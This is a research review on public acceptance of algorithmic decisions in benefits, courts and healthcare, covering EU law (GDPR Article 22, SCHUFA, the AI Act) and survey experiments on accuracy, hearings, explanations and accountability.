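Green's proposal allows for this. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, to show evidence that the planned oversight works, and to submit both to public review before adopting the system. This seems to be the strongest part of his argument. The research gives good reason to test a particular form of supervision before relying on it, though it doesn't establish that people can never supervise an algorithm. An agency could run such a test cheaply by slipping claims with known errors into an officer's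 workload and counting how many she finds.

Lawmakers still tend to treat a human's presence as the safeguard. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes it as the default answer in current American proposals for AI in government, including the White House's policy framework and state bills that require human review.

### When the law treats advice as a decision

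European law has tried to deal with nominal human review. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits decisions based solely on automated processing. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, an agency cannot avoid those limits by having an official press a button. Human involvement has to be more than a token gesture, and must come from somebody with the authority and competence to change the decision. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 sets a similar test, under which a decision is solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in it.

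The Court of Justice went further in December 2023 with its SCHUFA ruling (case C-634/21). A bank had refused a loan applicant after receiving a poor credit score from SCHUFA, and the applicant asked the agency how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only a general description and said that its customers made the decisions. The Home Office had similarly defended its visa tool by saying that it allocated applications without deciding them.

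The court rejected SCHUFA's argument. The test was whether the bank "draws strongly" on the score, and in this case a low score led to a refusal almost every time. The court was also concerned about a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. The applicant could ask the bank for an explanation, but the bank wouldn't know how the score worked. The agency would know, but would have no duty to explain it.

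Under this ruling, a recommendation can count as a decision if the person who receives it nearly always follows it. The test concerns what people do with the advice, so the same software could fall under Article 22 in one office but not in another. This makes sense given the research on deference, but a high rate of agreement might mean either that officials defer blindly or that they check carefully and find the software is right.

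Article 22 allows fully automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises them and includes suitable safeguards. The last condition matters most for public agencies, since a parliament can pass a law that lets a benefits office decide claims by computer.

The European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital law. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, objected in its *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) that the change would move the article away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi said the change would also have made automated decisions easier to justify in contracts, and it welcomed the decision of the Council, where the member states' governments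 negotiate, to drop the change from its draft. The change would probably have had little effect on benefit claims, because a claimant has no contract with the agency.

The Council seems unlikely to bring back the rewrite. Its presidency's June note, *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (Council of the EU, 2026), lists many planned changes to the GDPR but none to Article 22. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October. Four days later, the European Parliament had still not adopted its own, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026). The two have to negotiate before anything becomes law, and until then Article 22 applies in its original form.

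### Courts, benefits and triage under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act mainly classifies systems by their purpose. Its high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits and systems that hospitals use for emergency triage. This is closer to the caution of the patients in Aachen than to the view that sorting is just administration.

For courts, the high-risk list covers AI that helps a judge research and interpret the facts and the law, or apply the law to a case. It excludes purely administrative tasks, such as removing names from judgments. The Act's preamble says that AI may support judges but that a human must still make the final decision.

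The Act mentions research and interpretation together, whereas the Lithuanians surveyed by Barysė and Sarel wanted considerably more automation in gathering information than in interpreting it. An exception may bring the Act closer to their preferences by letting a system on the list avoid the high-risk label if it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares for a human assessment, and doesn't significantly influence the outcome. A tool that finds documents might qualify, but one that assesses what they prove probably would not. The exception never applies to systems that profile people, so it would be hard to use it for a risk score like Maureen's.

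Providers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

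These duties answer part of Green's criticism, since they account for the possibility that a human is present without being useful. But people who know about a bias may still have it, and the Act doesn't explicitly require an agency to measure how many errors its reviewers catch. It also doesn't generally require a human to approve each decision. A benefits office could meet the oversight duty by monitoring the system as a whole, but it would still have to comply with Article 22 for each claimant.

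The duties for these systems were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest. The Council's ambassadors confirmed a compromise on the AI Act on 13 May 2026, which includes changes to the high-risk obligations, according to dig.watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*. An analysis published by EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce, reports that the Act still classifies systems by risk. The oversight rules are therefore a better guide to what the EU intends than to how its agencies currently work.

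### Do people and the law draw the same line?

The table compares the American ratings with how European law would probably treat each procedure, assuming the decision seriously affects a person. The comparison fits the school and refugee stories best, because a separate EU directive covers police work and the police story concerned an area rather than an individual.

| Procedure | Average fairness | Probable treatment under Article 22 |
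|---|---|---|
| Human always makes a separate analysis | 5.20 | Human decision |
| Human alone | 4.89 | Human decision |
| Human usually follows the machine | 4.84 | Automated decision in cases that the human doesn't really examine |
| Machine alone | 4.64 | Automated decision, lawful only under an exception |

People's ratings are consistent with the law at the two extremes. People gave the lowest ratings to decisions made by a machine alone, which also face the strictest rules. They gave the highest ratings to decisions in which an official always makes a separate analysis, which fall outside Article 22.

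The law and the respondents differ most on light review. On average, respondents rated it close to a human working alone, but the law would probably treat many lightly reviewed decisions like a machine's. The research on deference suggests that the law is right to be stricter. People who read a few sentences about a procedure can't tell whether an official catches mistakes, so their ratings are evidence about which arrangements would cause resentment, but not about which ones protect applicants.

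The law can allow full automation if a parliament authorises it with suitable safeguards, even though respondents rated it lowest. Their objection was mild in this experiment, however, as they still rated it 4.64 out of 7. The respondents were also American, and Europeans might accept more or less automation.

Another difference between the survey and the law is that participants judged a procedure as a whole, including the chance that an official would look closely at a case, while Article 22 applies to each decision separately. If an officer examines one claim in ten, only that claimant is sure to get a human decision, but all ten receive the same letter with the same officer's name on it. Maureen could find out whether she got a human decision only if the council recorded when its officers did their own analysis and when they simply agreed with the software.

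## How far do accuracy, cost, stakes and the outcome explain acceptance?

The simplest explanation is that people accept AI where they think it works. They might welcome software that adds up Maureen's income but object to software that decides who lives with her, because they expect it to be good at the first job and bad at the second. If this is right, people should care a lot about accuracy and want a human mainly where the software makes mistakes.

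### Accuracy and cost in permit decisions

In December 2019, Horvath and colleagues ran a preregistered conjoint experiment in which 2,143 people in Britain chose between systems for processing permits. Everyone compared pairs of systems for both work visas and residents' parking permits. For parking, about half read that officials had limited discretion because permits depended on location, and the rest read that officials had a lot of discretion because permits depended on need and caring responsibilities. Every system used AI, so nobody could choose a purely human one.

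The table shows how much each change in a system affected how often people chose it, in percentage points.

| Change in the system | Visas | Parking, limited discretion | Parking, wide discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's accuracy rises from 80% to 90% | +8 | +7 | +4 |
| Accuracy rises from 80% to 99% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| Cost per application rises from £10 to £100 | −8 | −18 | −18 |
| Cost rises from £10 to £1,000 | −20 | not tested | not tested |
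| Human share of the decision rises from 0% to 25% | +1 | +1 | +4 |
| Human share rises from 0% to 75% | +4 | +3 | +1 |
| Applicants lose the right to appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |

The features varied at random, so we can compare their effects directly. For visa decisions, the largest increase in accuracy raised acceptance of a system more than four times as much as the largest increase in human involvement did.

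This comparison depends on the levels the researchers chose, though. Going from 80% to 99% accuracy cuts mistakes from one in five to one in a hundred. For visas, each percentage point of accuracy between 90% and 99% added about 1.1 points of support, so going from 95% to 99% might have added only about 4 points, as much as the human involvement did. The experiment shows that people would give up some human involvement for a big gain in accuracy, but it doesn't show that accuracy matters more in general.

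The vague description may also explain why human involvement had a small effect. In the text, an administrator processed the application with, for example, "75% of the decision made by the computer algorithm". This could mean that the administrator handled a quarter of the applications, did one of the four stages, or gave an opinion that counted for a quarter. An administrator processed the application even when the algorithm made 100% of the decision, which may have reassured people who wanted a human involved at some point.

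Horvath and colleagues found little evidence that people valued human involvement more when the algorithm was less accurate, as they should have if they wanted humans mainly to catch mistakes. In the University of Exeter's *Human input boosts citizens’ acceptance of AI and perceptions of fairness*, Horvath says that people want technology that works and would do without heavy human supervision if they had it. The results support this trade-off, but they don't show that people stop caring about human involvement once the technology works.

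The Exeter summary also reports that people favoured AI where they thought officials had too much discretion. This finding rests on the parking permits based on need, where a 25% human share did slightly better than a 75% share. The evidence is thin because the 4-point gain at 25% was significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than the usual 5%.

Cost affected people's choices much more than it affected their views on fairness. In the visa task, raising the cost to £1,000 reduced support more than twice as much as removing the right to appeal, but the two changes had the same effect on fairness ratings. A government that automates to save money may therefore win support without convincing people that the procedure is fair. It is unclear whose money people had in mind, because the paper lists the cost as the applicant's but describes it as the government's in its example of the visa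 task.

### When a doctor says the AI is more accurate

Accuracy also mattered in an American experiment on diagnosis, but it didn't persuade everyone. In *Diverse patients’ attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*, Robertson, Woods and colleagues (2023) surveyed 2,675 people in early 2021. Participants imagined that their family doctor wanted a second opinion on possible leukaemia or sleep apnoea, which interrupts breathing during sleep. They chose between seeing a specialist and going to a clinic where a machine did all the analysis. The researchers varied eight features of the story. After weighting the answers to match the American population, they found that 47.1% chose the AI clinic.

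In some versions, the doctor said that studies in leading journals had proved the AI more accurate than specialists. This raised the odds of choosing the AI clinic by 48%, which would take the overall share choosing it from roughly 42% to 52%.

The doctor's encouragement raised the odds by 25%, or about six percentage points. In these versions, the doctor had been recommending the AI clinic to all patients, and a nurse had already confirmed that appointments were available. Some people may have taken the easy option, and others may have seen the recommendation as evidence that the clinic was good. A promise that trained counsellors would listen to the patient had about the same effect. Saying that the AI would tailor its advice to the patient, or that its designers had tested it for racial or financial bias, made no significant difference.

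By this estimate, nearly half of the participants would still choose the specialist after hearing that the AI was more accurate. Robertson and colleagues had seen the same preference in interviews with 24 patients in Tucson, Arizona, most of them over 50. Most of the patients still wanted to see only the oncologist when interviewers described an AI lab as more accurate.

Some people may not have believed the claim. Several of the Tucson patients said their own experience with technology made them think the AI could be wrong. But disbelief is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the American experiment with four procedures measured people's beliefs about accuracy, and these didn't explain why they found the machine less fair than a human.

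### Getting what you asked for

People also readily accept algorithmic decisions if they are reasonably sure of getting something they want, according to research at Radboud University in the Netherlands described in AIhub's *Benefits and control influence the acceptance of automated decision-making* (2023).

In *AI Resource Allocation*, Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025) measured how much winning and losing matter. They asked 929 people in Germany to imagine that an AI was allocating tasks at work, working-time arrangements, allotment gardens and kindergarten places. Participants stated their preferences, waited while the system appeared to collect those of 40 other people, and then learned whether they had got what they wanted, which the experiment decided at random.

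People who got their choice rated the fairness of the result 1.44 points higher on a five-point scale than people who didn't. They also rated the fairness of the procedure 0.83 points higher, although both groups went through the same one. Their trust was 0.65 points higher and their acceptance 0.69 points higher. How much the researchers explained about the AI made no overall difference. People rated the AI higher for tasks they saw as more mechanical, but only by about 0.1 points per standard deviation.

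People who lost out might have judged a human official just as harshly, but Esch and colleagues didn't test this. Formosa and colleagues did compare AI with a human, in an experiment on medical decisions. People preferred the human even when the patient was given the kidney or ventilator, and the preference was somewhat stronger when the patient was refused, so bad news may lower people's opinion of an AI more than their opinion of a human.

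A favourable result also can't explain opinions that people form before they know the result. Maureen will find out whether she has lost money only when the council writes to her, but most people in these surveys judged a procedure without knowing how it would treat them. They could only guess, and someone who expects to lose under any system has little reason to object to AI in particular.

The effect of losing is a particular problem for triage, because an AI that ranks people for something scarce will always disappoint some of them, even if greater accuracy puts the right people first.

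### Who should get the vaccine first?

People also care about results that affect strangers. In *Using automated decision-making (ADM) to allocate COVID-19 vaccinations?* (2021), Lünich and Kieslich surveyed 1,602 people in Germany in March and April 2021, when vaccines were scarce. Participants read that either a computer system or STIKO, the German vaccination commission, had drawn up a plan that gave priority to either teachers or prisoners. Both groups were at high risk of infection, but participants liked the idea of vaccinating teachers early (4.31 out of 5) much more than vaccinating prisoners early (2.09).

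The plan that put prisoners first scored 0.66 points lower on a five-point scale of legitimacy. Lünich and Kieslich had expected people who trusted the decision-maker to mind an unpopular plan less, but found no sign of this for either the computer system or the commission. They conclude that legitimacy depended most on whether people liked the result. They didn't directly compare the size of this effect with that of trust, so this conclusion is less firm than the finding about trust.

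The measure of legitimacy probably exaggerates the effect. It combined four statements, including "I agree with the decision" and "I am satisfied with the decision". Someone who opposes vaccinating prisoners first will reject both, even if she thinks the commission had the right to decide. Asking whether people should follow the plan even if they disagree with it might have produced a smaller gap.

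People who trusted AI more did, however, think it more suitable for distributing vaccines. Trust may therefore help a government introduce an AI system without protecting the government from anger at the system's decisions.

Some of that anger can be justified. Lünich and Kieslich describe software that assigned vaccination appointments in Bavaria by age. It gave younger people in the risk group a random age between 80 and 100, so most of them went ahead of people who were 80. Few 80-year-olds got an appointment, and staff had to contact them by hand. People noticed this mistake because the result was absurd, but they might not notice a subtler one.

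### Good results don't excuse bad reasons

A good result can also lose its appeal when people learn how the system reached it. Martin and Waldman asked Americans on Amazon's Mechanical Turk about company decisions, such as whom to hire, which insurance claims to pay and which songs to suggest. Participants used a slider, scored from −100 to 100, to show how far they agreed that each decision was legitimate. The table gives the average ratings.

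| What participants read about the algorithm | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The decision and outcome only | 33 | −4 |
| The person could appeal | 36 | 18 |
| It partly used the person's race | −34 | −44 |
| It partly used race, and the person could appeal | −25 | −33 |

People thought a good decision that partly used race was much less legitimate than a bad decision with no such flaw. The right to appeal raised the rating of a bad outcome by 22 points, but it did far less to make up for the use of race. An algorithm that partly relied on the day of the week also lost legitimacy, though less than one that used race.

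Participants weren't told whether race or the day of the week made the predictions more accurate, so they may have taken these factors as signs that the system was inaccurate as well as unfair. To separate these two concerns, researchers would have to tell participants that a seemingly irrelevant factor improves the predictions. This matters for risk scores like Maureen's, which may depend on statistical patterns that a claimant would find arbitrary.

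People seem to object to the use of race whether an algorithm or a person makes the decision. One of the nine surveys appears to have described the same kinds of decisions as made by people. In that survey, the use of race lowered legitimacy by 40 points, compared with 42 in the matching survey about algorithms. An agency would therefore gain little legitimacy by replacing its software with officials who used the same factors.

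### Do higher stakes make people warier?

Researchers disagree about whether people are less willing to accept AI when more depends on the decision. Martin and Waldman found that important decisions, such as those about hiring and insurance, scored 47 points lower than decisions about adverts and music when the story mentioned only the decision. When the stories also covered outcomes and arbitrary factors, the gap was 23 points for decisions made by an algorithm and 26 for those made by people. People may be more critical of important decisions whoever makes them.

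In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* (Filiz, Judek and colleagues, 2023), students in Germany chose between a human expert and an algorithm for either a serious job (driving passengers, reading MRI scans or assessing criminal case files) or a trivial one (matching people for dates, choosing recipes or forecasting the weather). They knew that the algorithm succeeded 70% of the time and the expert 60%, and they earned €4 if the job succeeded. The more serious the consequences, the more often they chose the human, despite the lower chance of success.

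A 2020 survey experiment by Theo Araujo and colleagues, which Martin and Waldman cite, points the other way. A national sample of 958 people in the Netherlands judged specific decisions in media, health and justice made by either human experts or AI. For high-impact decisions, they rated AI as highly as the experts or higher. The participants were generally worried about the risks of automated decisions in society, so people may be warier of automated decisions in general than of specific ones.

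The question format might explain the conflict. The Dutch participants rated decisions, whereas the German students had to pick who would do the job, so they might have felt they would be responsible if they chose the algorithm and it failed. But having to choose doesn't always make people warier when the stakes are high. Robertson and colleagues also made people choose, and they were about as willing to use the AI clinic for leukaemia, which can be fatal, as for sleep apnoea.

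A more likely explanation is that the stakes changed along with the job. Weather forecasts already rely on computers, whereas few people have seen software assess a criminal case, so the students in Filiz and colleagues' study may have been reacting to what seemed normal. Robertson and colleagues changed only the disease, and their result suggests that severity alone has little effect on acceptance, although patients in Cologne were less willing to accept AI for more serious diseases.

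*Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) cites evidence that people care more about both accuracy and fairness when the stakes are high. High stakes could therefore also make people want AI more if they think it is more accurate or less biased than an official, and less if they think the opposite. These beliefs could explain the Dutch ratings, but not the German choices, because those students knew that the algorithm was more likely to succeed.

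But the students had little to lose by choosing the human. The algorithm's higher success rate was worth only 40 cents to them on average, and no one would be hurt in a crash. Their choices may reflect their views about who ought to drive a car or read a scan, rather than how they would act if their own safety depended on it.

*Raising the Stakes* (2025) reports an experiment in which 52 people made decisions with AI support. Those with more at stake were more likely to rely on the AI when they shouldn't have. The sample was small, but the result suggests that someone who wants a human to make an important decision may still rely heavily on AI advice when she makes one herself.

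None of this supports a simple rule that people accept AI for minor decisions and reject it for major ones. To find out whether the stakes matter to claimants, a council would have to keep the task the same and vary only the amount at stake. For example, it could ask them whether they object more to software checking Maureen's bank statements when a mistake could make her lose her flat than when it could make her lose £5 a week.

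### What remains unexplained

Accuracy explains acceptance best where there is a right answer. Software can be right or wrong about Maureen's income, but "99% of decisions are correct" means much less when officials must decide whose need is greater. This may be why accuracy affected acceptance least for parking permits based on need. Better software could therefore make people more comfortable with AI in fact-finding without changing their minds about triage, where they may disagree about who should come first.

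Beliefs about accuracy also poorly explain why acceptance differs between stages. Patients in Cologne were about as confident in AI at one stage of care as at another, but still wanted a doctor to supervise it. The outcome can't explain why Germans rated the EU budget lower when AI alone had decided it, because the budget was the same in every version.

Some of the variation in acceptance comes from differences among the people judging the system. In the diagnosis experiment, political conservatives had 35% lower odds of choosing the AI clinic, and people who considered religion important had 36% lower odds. These differences are about as large as the effect of telling people that the AI was more accurate. However, the researchers couldn't assign politics or religion at random, so other differences between the groups may explain the results. *Humans vs. AI* (2023), a survey of 6,643 people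 in ten European countries, also found that trust and political attitudes shaped views of AI. A more accurate system might do little to change opinions based on politics or faith.

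## Do people want to be heard, seen as individuals and able to hold someone to account?

Maureen might not want software to handle her benefit claim, even if she accepts that it gets claims right more often than officers do. She may want to tell a person about her nephew, or worry that a program will treat her like every other pensioner with a spare room. She may also want to know whom to blame if the council gets it wrong. Researchers have tested all three reasons, mostly with short stories about courts and hospitals.

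### A hearing before a machine

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought that court decisions differ from others because the people affected take part by presenting evidence and arguments. If a machine can't respond to arguments, a hearing in front of one is a pretence. People who share this view should rate an AI judge no higher for holding a hearing.

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, tested this with 1,710 Americans in September 2020. Participants read about John Smith, who wanted a refund for a camera, bail on a drugs charge or a lighter sentence for manslaughter, and always lost. The study randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing and whether the reasoning was easy to follow. At the algorithm's hearings, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and the algorithm assessed his credibility and emotions.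 When the reasoning was easy to follow, the decision-maker used a flowchart that anyone could retrace.

On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the procedure 0.47 points less fair when an algorithm decided than when a human did. A hearing raised the rating by 0.30 points and clear reasoning raised it by 0.31. A second experiment, in March 2021, used only the bail story and had 5,086 participants. A hearing and clear reasoning raised ratings by nearly the same amounts as before, and the gap between human and algorithm was slightly larger, at 0.58 points. The table shows the average ratings in that experiment.

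| Procedure | Human judge | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| No hearing | 4.59 | 4.08 |
| Hearing | 4.95 | 4.30 |
| Reasoning hard to follow | 4.60 | 4.06 |
| Reasoning easy to follow | 4.94 | 4.32 |

People rated the algorithm as less fair than a human when neither held a hearing, but adding a hearing to the algorithm's process closed a little under half of that gap. Clear reasoning closed about as much. People rated an algorithm that offered both about as fair as a human who offered neither, which Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia call "algorithmic offsetting".

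The offset works only if the machine offers something the human doesn't. When both held a hearing, the human scored 0.65 points higher, a slightly larger gap than when neither did. A court that already hears people and explains its rulings would probably still seem less fair if it switched to AI. Offsetting is more promising for decisions that officials make from paperwork, without a hearing, such as Maureen's.

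People seem to value a hearing before a machine, but probably somewhat less than one before a human. The difference wasn't significant in either experiment, but it was in the same direction in both (0.34 points in the first and 0.13 in the second). Combining the two estimates, with more weight on the larger experiment, gives a difference of about 0.17 points, which is just short of significance.

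Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia also used a mediation analysis to estimate why people thought the algorithm was less fair in the bail story. Beliefs about its accuracy explained 29% of the gap in perceived fairness, and beliefs about whether it considered all the facts explained 27%. Beliefs about whether it understood John's perspective accounted for 12%, and beliefs about whether John felt he could voice his arguments for only 2%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the gap has more to do with how well people expect a machine to decide than with anything distinctively human.

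The 2% figure is weak evidence that people don't care about being heard, because the human and the algorithm were equally likely to hold a hearing, which gave John much the same opportunity to speak with either. An agency might introduce AI to avoid spending time on hearings, and the loss of voice could matter a lot in that case. The figure for accuracy is also uncertain, because Hermstrüwer and Langenbach found that beliefs about accuracy explained no significant part of the machine's disadvantage in their experiment. Both analyses assume that no other factor affects both people's beliefs about a decision-maker and their fairness ratings.

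AI systems can now respond to arguments, so a hearing before one is less of a pretence. The Irish Times' *Research raises concerns about impact on justice systems of using AI* (2026) describes a study by Oisin Suttle and David Lillis, which found that an AI judge can "be talked into a verdict", "sometimes to a striking degree". Maureen could therefore influence the result by speaking, but so could a landlord with a better lawyer, and a judge who is too easily persuaded doesn't give either of them a fair hearing.

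Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia worry that an agency could hold long hearings that never change the machine's decision. People might rate the procedure as fair because they can't tell that what they said had no effect. The agency could check for this by changing what a claimant says in a test case and seeing whether the decision changes when it should.

### Being treated as a type

People may also object to AI because of uniqueness neglect, the worry that it will overlook what is particular to their case. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, proposed this as the main reason people prefer human healthcare providers. In their first study, 40% of students offered a stress assessment by a human accepted, compared with 26% of those offered one by an equally accurate computer.

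That difference shows that people prefer humans but not why, so Longoni and colleagues tested uniqueness neglect further. People who saw themselves as more unique resisted medical AI more, and a mediation analysis linked their resistance to the worry that AI would neglect their uniqueness. The resistance disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised, when the patient was somebody else, or when the AI only supported a human's decision.

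The result about other patients is the most informative, because if people simply thought AI was bad at medicine, they should have objected to it for others too. The result also suggests a problem with surveys about public services, because people may be more relaxed about AI handling a stranger's claim than their own.

In its summary of the research, NYU Stern quotes Bonezzi recommending that providers make care feel more personal and have doctors verify the AI's advice. The evidence for making care feel more personal is mixed, because a promise of tailored advice made no significant difference in the diagnosis experiment by Robertson and colleagues. Participants may not have believed the promise, or may have paid little attention to it because they also learned about several other features of the AI clinic.

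Uniqueness neglect also can't explain why people object to AI in cases that aren't their own. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, 2,280 people read about patients who got medical advice. The advice was identical, but people rated it less reliable and less empathetic when it was labelled as coming from an AI, or from a human and an AI together, than when it was labelled as coming from a human alone. People also preferred a human judge for John Smith, who was a stranger to them. Distrust of AI in general seems a simpler explanation, though readers may have imagined themselves in these people's places.

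In three of Longoni and colleagues' studies, people compared two providers with different records for skin cancer screening, emergency triage or pacemaker surgery. They rated their preference from 1 to 7, where 4 meant no preference and higher numbers favoured the second provider. When the first was a human and the second a much more accurate AI, the averages were 5.97 for screening, 5.54 for triage and 5.48 for surgery, so people clearly preferred the AI, even for triage.

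Longoni and colleagues concluded that people resisted AI even when it performed better, because they preferred the better provider more strongly when it was human. Critics replied that accuracy had a much larger effect than whether the provider was human. Longoni and colleagues answered that they had claimed only that people prefer humans when all else is equal. The two sides mostly agree about the data, which suggest that uniqueness neglect counts against AI but that a large enough gain in accuracy can outweigh it.

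The triage result also makes the low support in Aachen look less like a fixed objection. Patients there had no information about how accurate the AI was and might have answered differently if they had known it was much better than the alternative.

*Uniqueness neglect on consumer resistance to AI* reports four later studies on the same worry and examines whether people resist AI because they don't trust dealing with it. If so, describing a service as personalised may do little to reduce resistance unless people trust the system that provides it.

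Maureen's worry would be reasonable, because her risk score is based partly on what other people did. An officer who is suspicious of every claim involving a spare bedroom would also be judging her partly by other people's behaviour, but she may find it easier to imagine changing the officer's mind.

### Explanations and respect

Some people may accept AI more readily if they understand how it reached its decision. Researchers at University College Dublin's business school and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 adults in Britain to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group read how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation.

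ResponseSource's November 2026 press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* reports that explanations raised people's confidence that the process was reliable from 2.82 to 4.22 on a seven-point scale. Emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60, still below the midpoint. The headline is too strong, because people who got an explanation only moved from distrust to near neutral.

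Explanations also made people less likely to say they would appeal. The average intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 with a general account of how the AI worked and 4.33 with an account of how it had reached its recommendation. Fewer appeals are good for a court if its rulings are right, but appeals are one of the main ways to correct wrong ones. The general account lowered the intention to appeal almost as much as the specific one, although only the specific one could help people spot a mistake in their own case.

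The researchers think explanations work mainly because they show respect, which would explain why the content mattered so little. Respect accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust, more than any other measured aspect of procedural justice. But respect and trust are similar feelings, and someone who feels better about a ruling may well report more of both.

The Dublin experiment covered only rulings made with AI, so it can't show whether explanations make up for something people dislike about AI or make any ruling easier to accept. The bail experiment by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia supports the second possibility, since clear reasoning raised ratings of the human judge by 0.34 points and of the algorithm by 0.26.

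People may nevertheless demand more explanation from a machine because they overestimate how well they understand humans. In *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021) tested this with experiments that asked people how well they understood the way a doctor or an algorithm makes a diagnosis, had them try to explain it, and then asked again. People who had to explain the doctor's reasoning lost more confidence in their understanding than those who had to explain the algorithm's, so they had understood the doctor less well than they first thought.

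This illusion seemed to make people more reluctant to use an algorithm. Cadario and colleagues also found that a brief explanation of how the algorithm worked made people more willing to use it. An advertising test for a skin cancer app suggested that such explanations also help outside a survey.

The illusion can't fully explain the preference for humans. In the bail story with hard-to-follow reasoning, participants read that nobody could describe in simple terms how the judge or algorithm had reached the decision. They still rated the judge 0.54 points fairer. Some may have assumed that they understood the judge anyway, but the gap was no smaller when the judge's and the algorithm's reasoning were both easy to follow.

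Explanations had mixed effects in other experiments. Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022) varied how much they told people about an automated loan decision. More information made people feel better informed, and those who felt better informed also found the system more trustworthy. But explanations made no overall difference in the experiment by Esch and colleagues, perhaps because winning or losing mattered more to their participants.

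### Can a machine judge right and wrong?

People may think that only a being with a mind should make decisions that seem to require moral judgment. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray tested this in nine studies, published as *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018). Their stories covered driving, law, medicine and the military. People disliked having machines make these decisions, even when the results were good, and the dislike was linked to a belief that machines can't fully think or feel.

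Bigman and Gray also tried to reduce the aversion. Limiting the machine to advice helped, and so did making it seem more expert or more capable of feeling, but the aversion was hard to remove completely. The result for advice fits the pattern in courts and hospitals, where people object much less to AI if a human decides. But people may also want a human to check for mistakes, so the result doesn't show that morality is the reason.

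If people object to AI because it can't make moral judgments, they should object more when a decision depends more on moral judgment. John's camera refund depended on whether there was a smudge on the lens, whereas his sentence depended partly on how much he was to blame. The human advantage was 0.35 points for the refund, 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for sentencing. Bigman and Gray's account predicts this order, but the differences could easily be due to chance. The experiment also wasn't precise enough to rule out a substantially larger human advantage for sentencing than for refunds.

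The divorce experiment in *Perceptions of Justice By Algorithms* gives this account some support, because only emotional complications lowered trust in the algorithm. But an emotional case isn't necessarily a moral one. A judge may need to understand a spouse's depression to predict how he will cope, without blaming anyone for it.

Politics also affects how people react to a machine's verdict. Liu and Moore, in *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, asked 804 people about stories in which an AI had detected statistical signs of human prejudice. The stories concerned LGBTQ+ rights or environmental protection and had a conservative or liberal slant. People's reactions depended on their general attitude to AI and on whether the story fitted their political beliefs. Someone who rejects machine verdicts because machines have no minds should reject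 them whichever side the verdicts favour. But the AI in this study only flagged a pattern for humans to act on, so people may not have seen it as passing judgment.

### Who answers for the decision?

A person who loses her benefit may want somebody to justify the decision, correct any mistake and face consequences if it was careless. Because nobody can discipline a program, people might accept software that does most of the work as long as a particular official is accountable for the result.

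Research on blame only partly supports the idea that people want a human they can hold to account. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), by Gabriel Lima and colleagues, reports two experiments on bail decisions, with 200 people each. Participants blamed an AI about as much as a human for the same decision, but they thought the human had a greater duty to oversee the task and deal with the consequences. They expected both the AI and the human to justify what they did, even when their role was only to give advice.

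When a human and a machine share a task, the human can get more of the blame. Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people about fatal accidents in cars that a human and a machine controlled together (*Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*, 2020). People put more blame on whichever one made a mistake, but when both did, they blamed the human more than the machine. An officer who fails to correct the council's software might also get most of the blame for its error. Green fears this will happen when agencies point to a human overseer.

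Following an AI's advice can also protect the human from blame. Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 Americans to act as jurors and judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient (*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, 2021). If the AI had recommended standard care, they judged a doctor who accepted the advice less harshly than one who rejected it. Doctors got no similar protection from rejecting advice to give unusual care and giving standard care instead. An officer who expects the public to think this way has a reason to follow the software even when she has doubts about a case.

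These studies measure whom people blame, but not whether they accept AI more readily when a human is accountable. The evidence on that question is indirect. People value the right to appeal against automated decisions, but they may want it mainly to correct errors. In Kirchberger's American survey, 94% said formal training in AI's limitations was essential or very important for trusting a doctor's decision, and 81% were very or extremely worried that doctors would rely on AI too much. These answers suggest people want the responsible human to be competent as well as accountable.

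### Comparing the reasons

*Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) compared several of these reasons. Each of its 589 American participants saw 12 of 100 uses of AI and marked whether each one was risky, beneficial, dishonest, unnatural or likely to reduce accountability. They then rated how acceptable each use was from 1 to 7. The table roughly matches some of the uses to stages of a decision.

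| Use of AI | Closest stage | Acceptability | Risky | Unnatural | Reduces accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fraud in financial transactions | Triage | 5.60 | 33% | 17% | 21% |
| Managing salary payments | Implementation | 4.22 | 50% | 26% | 60% |
| Triage in emergency departments | Triage | 3.75 | 68% | 38% | 46% |
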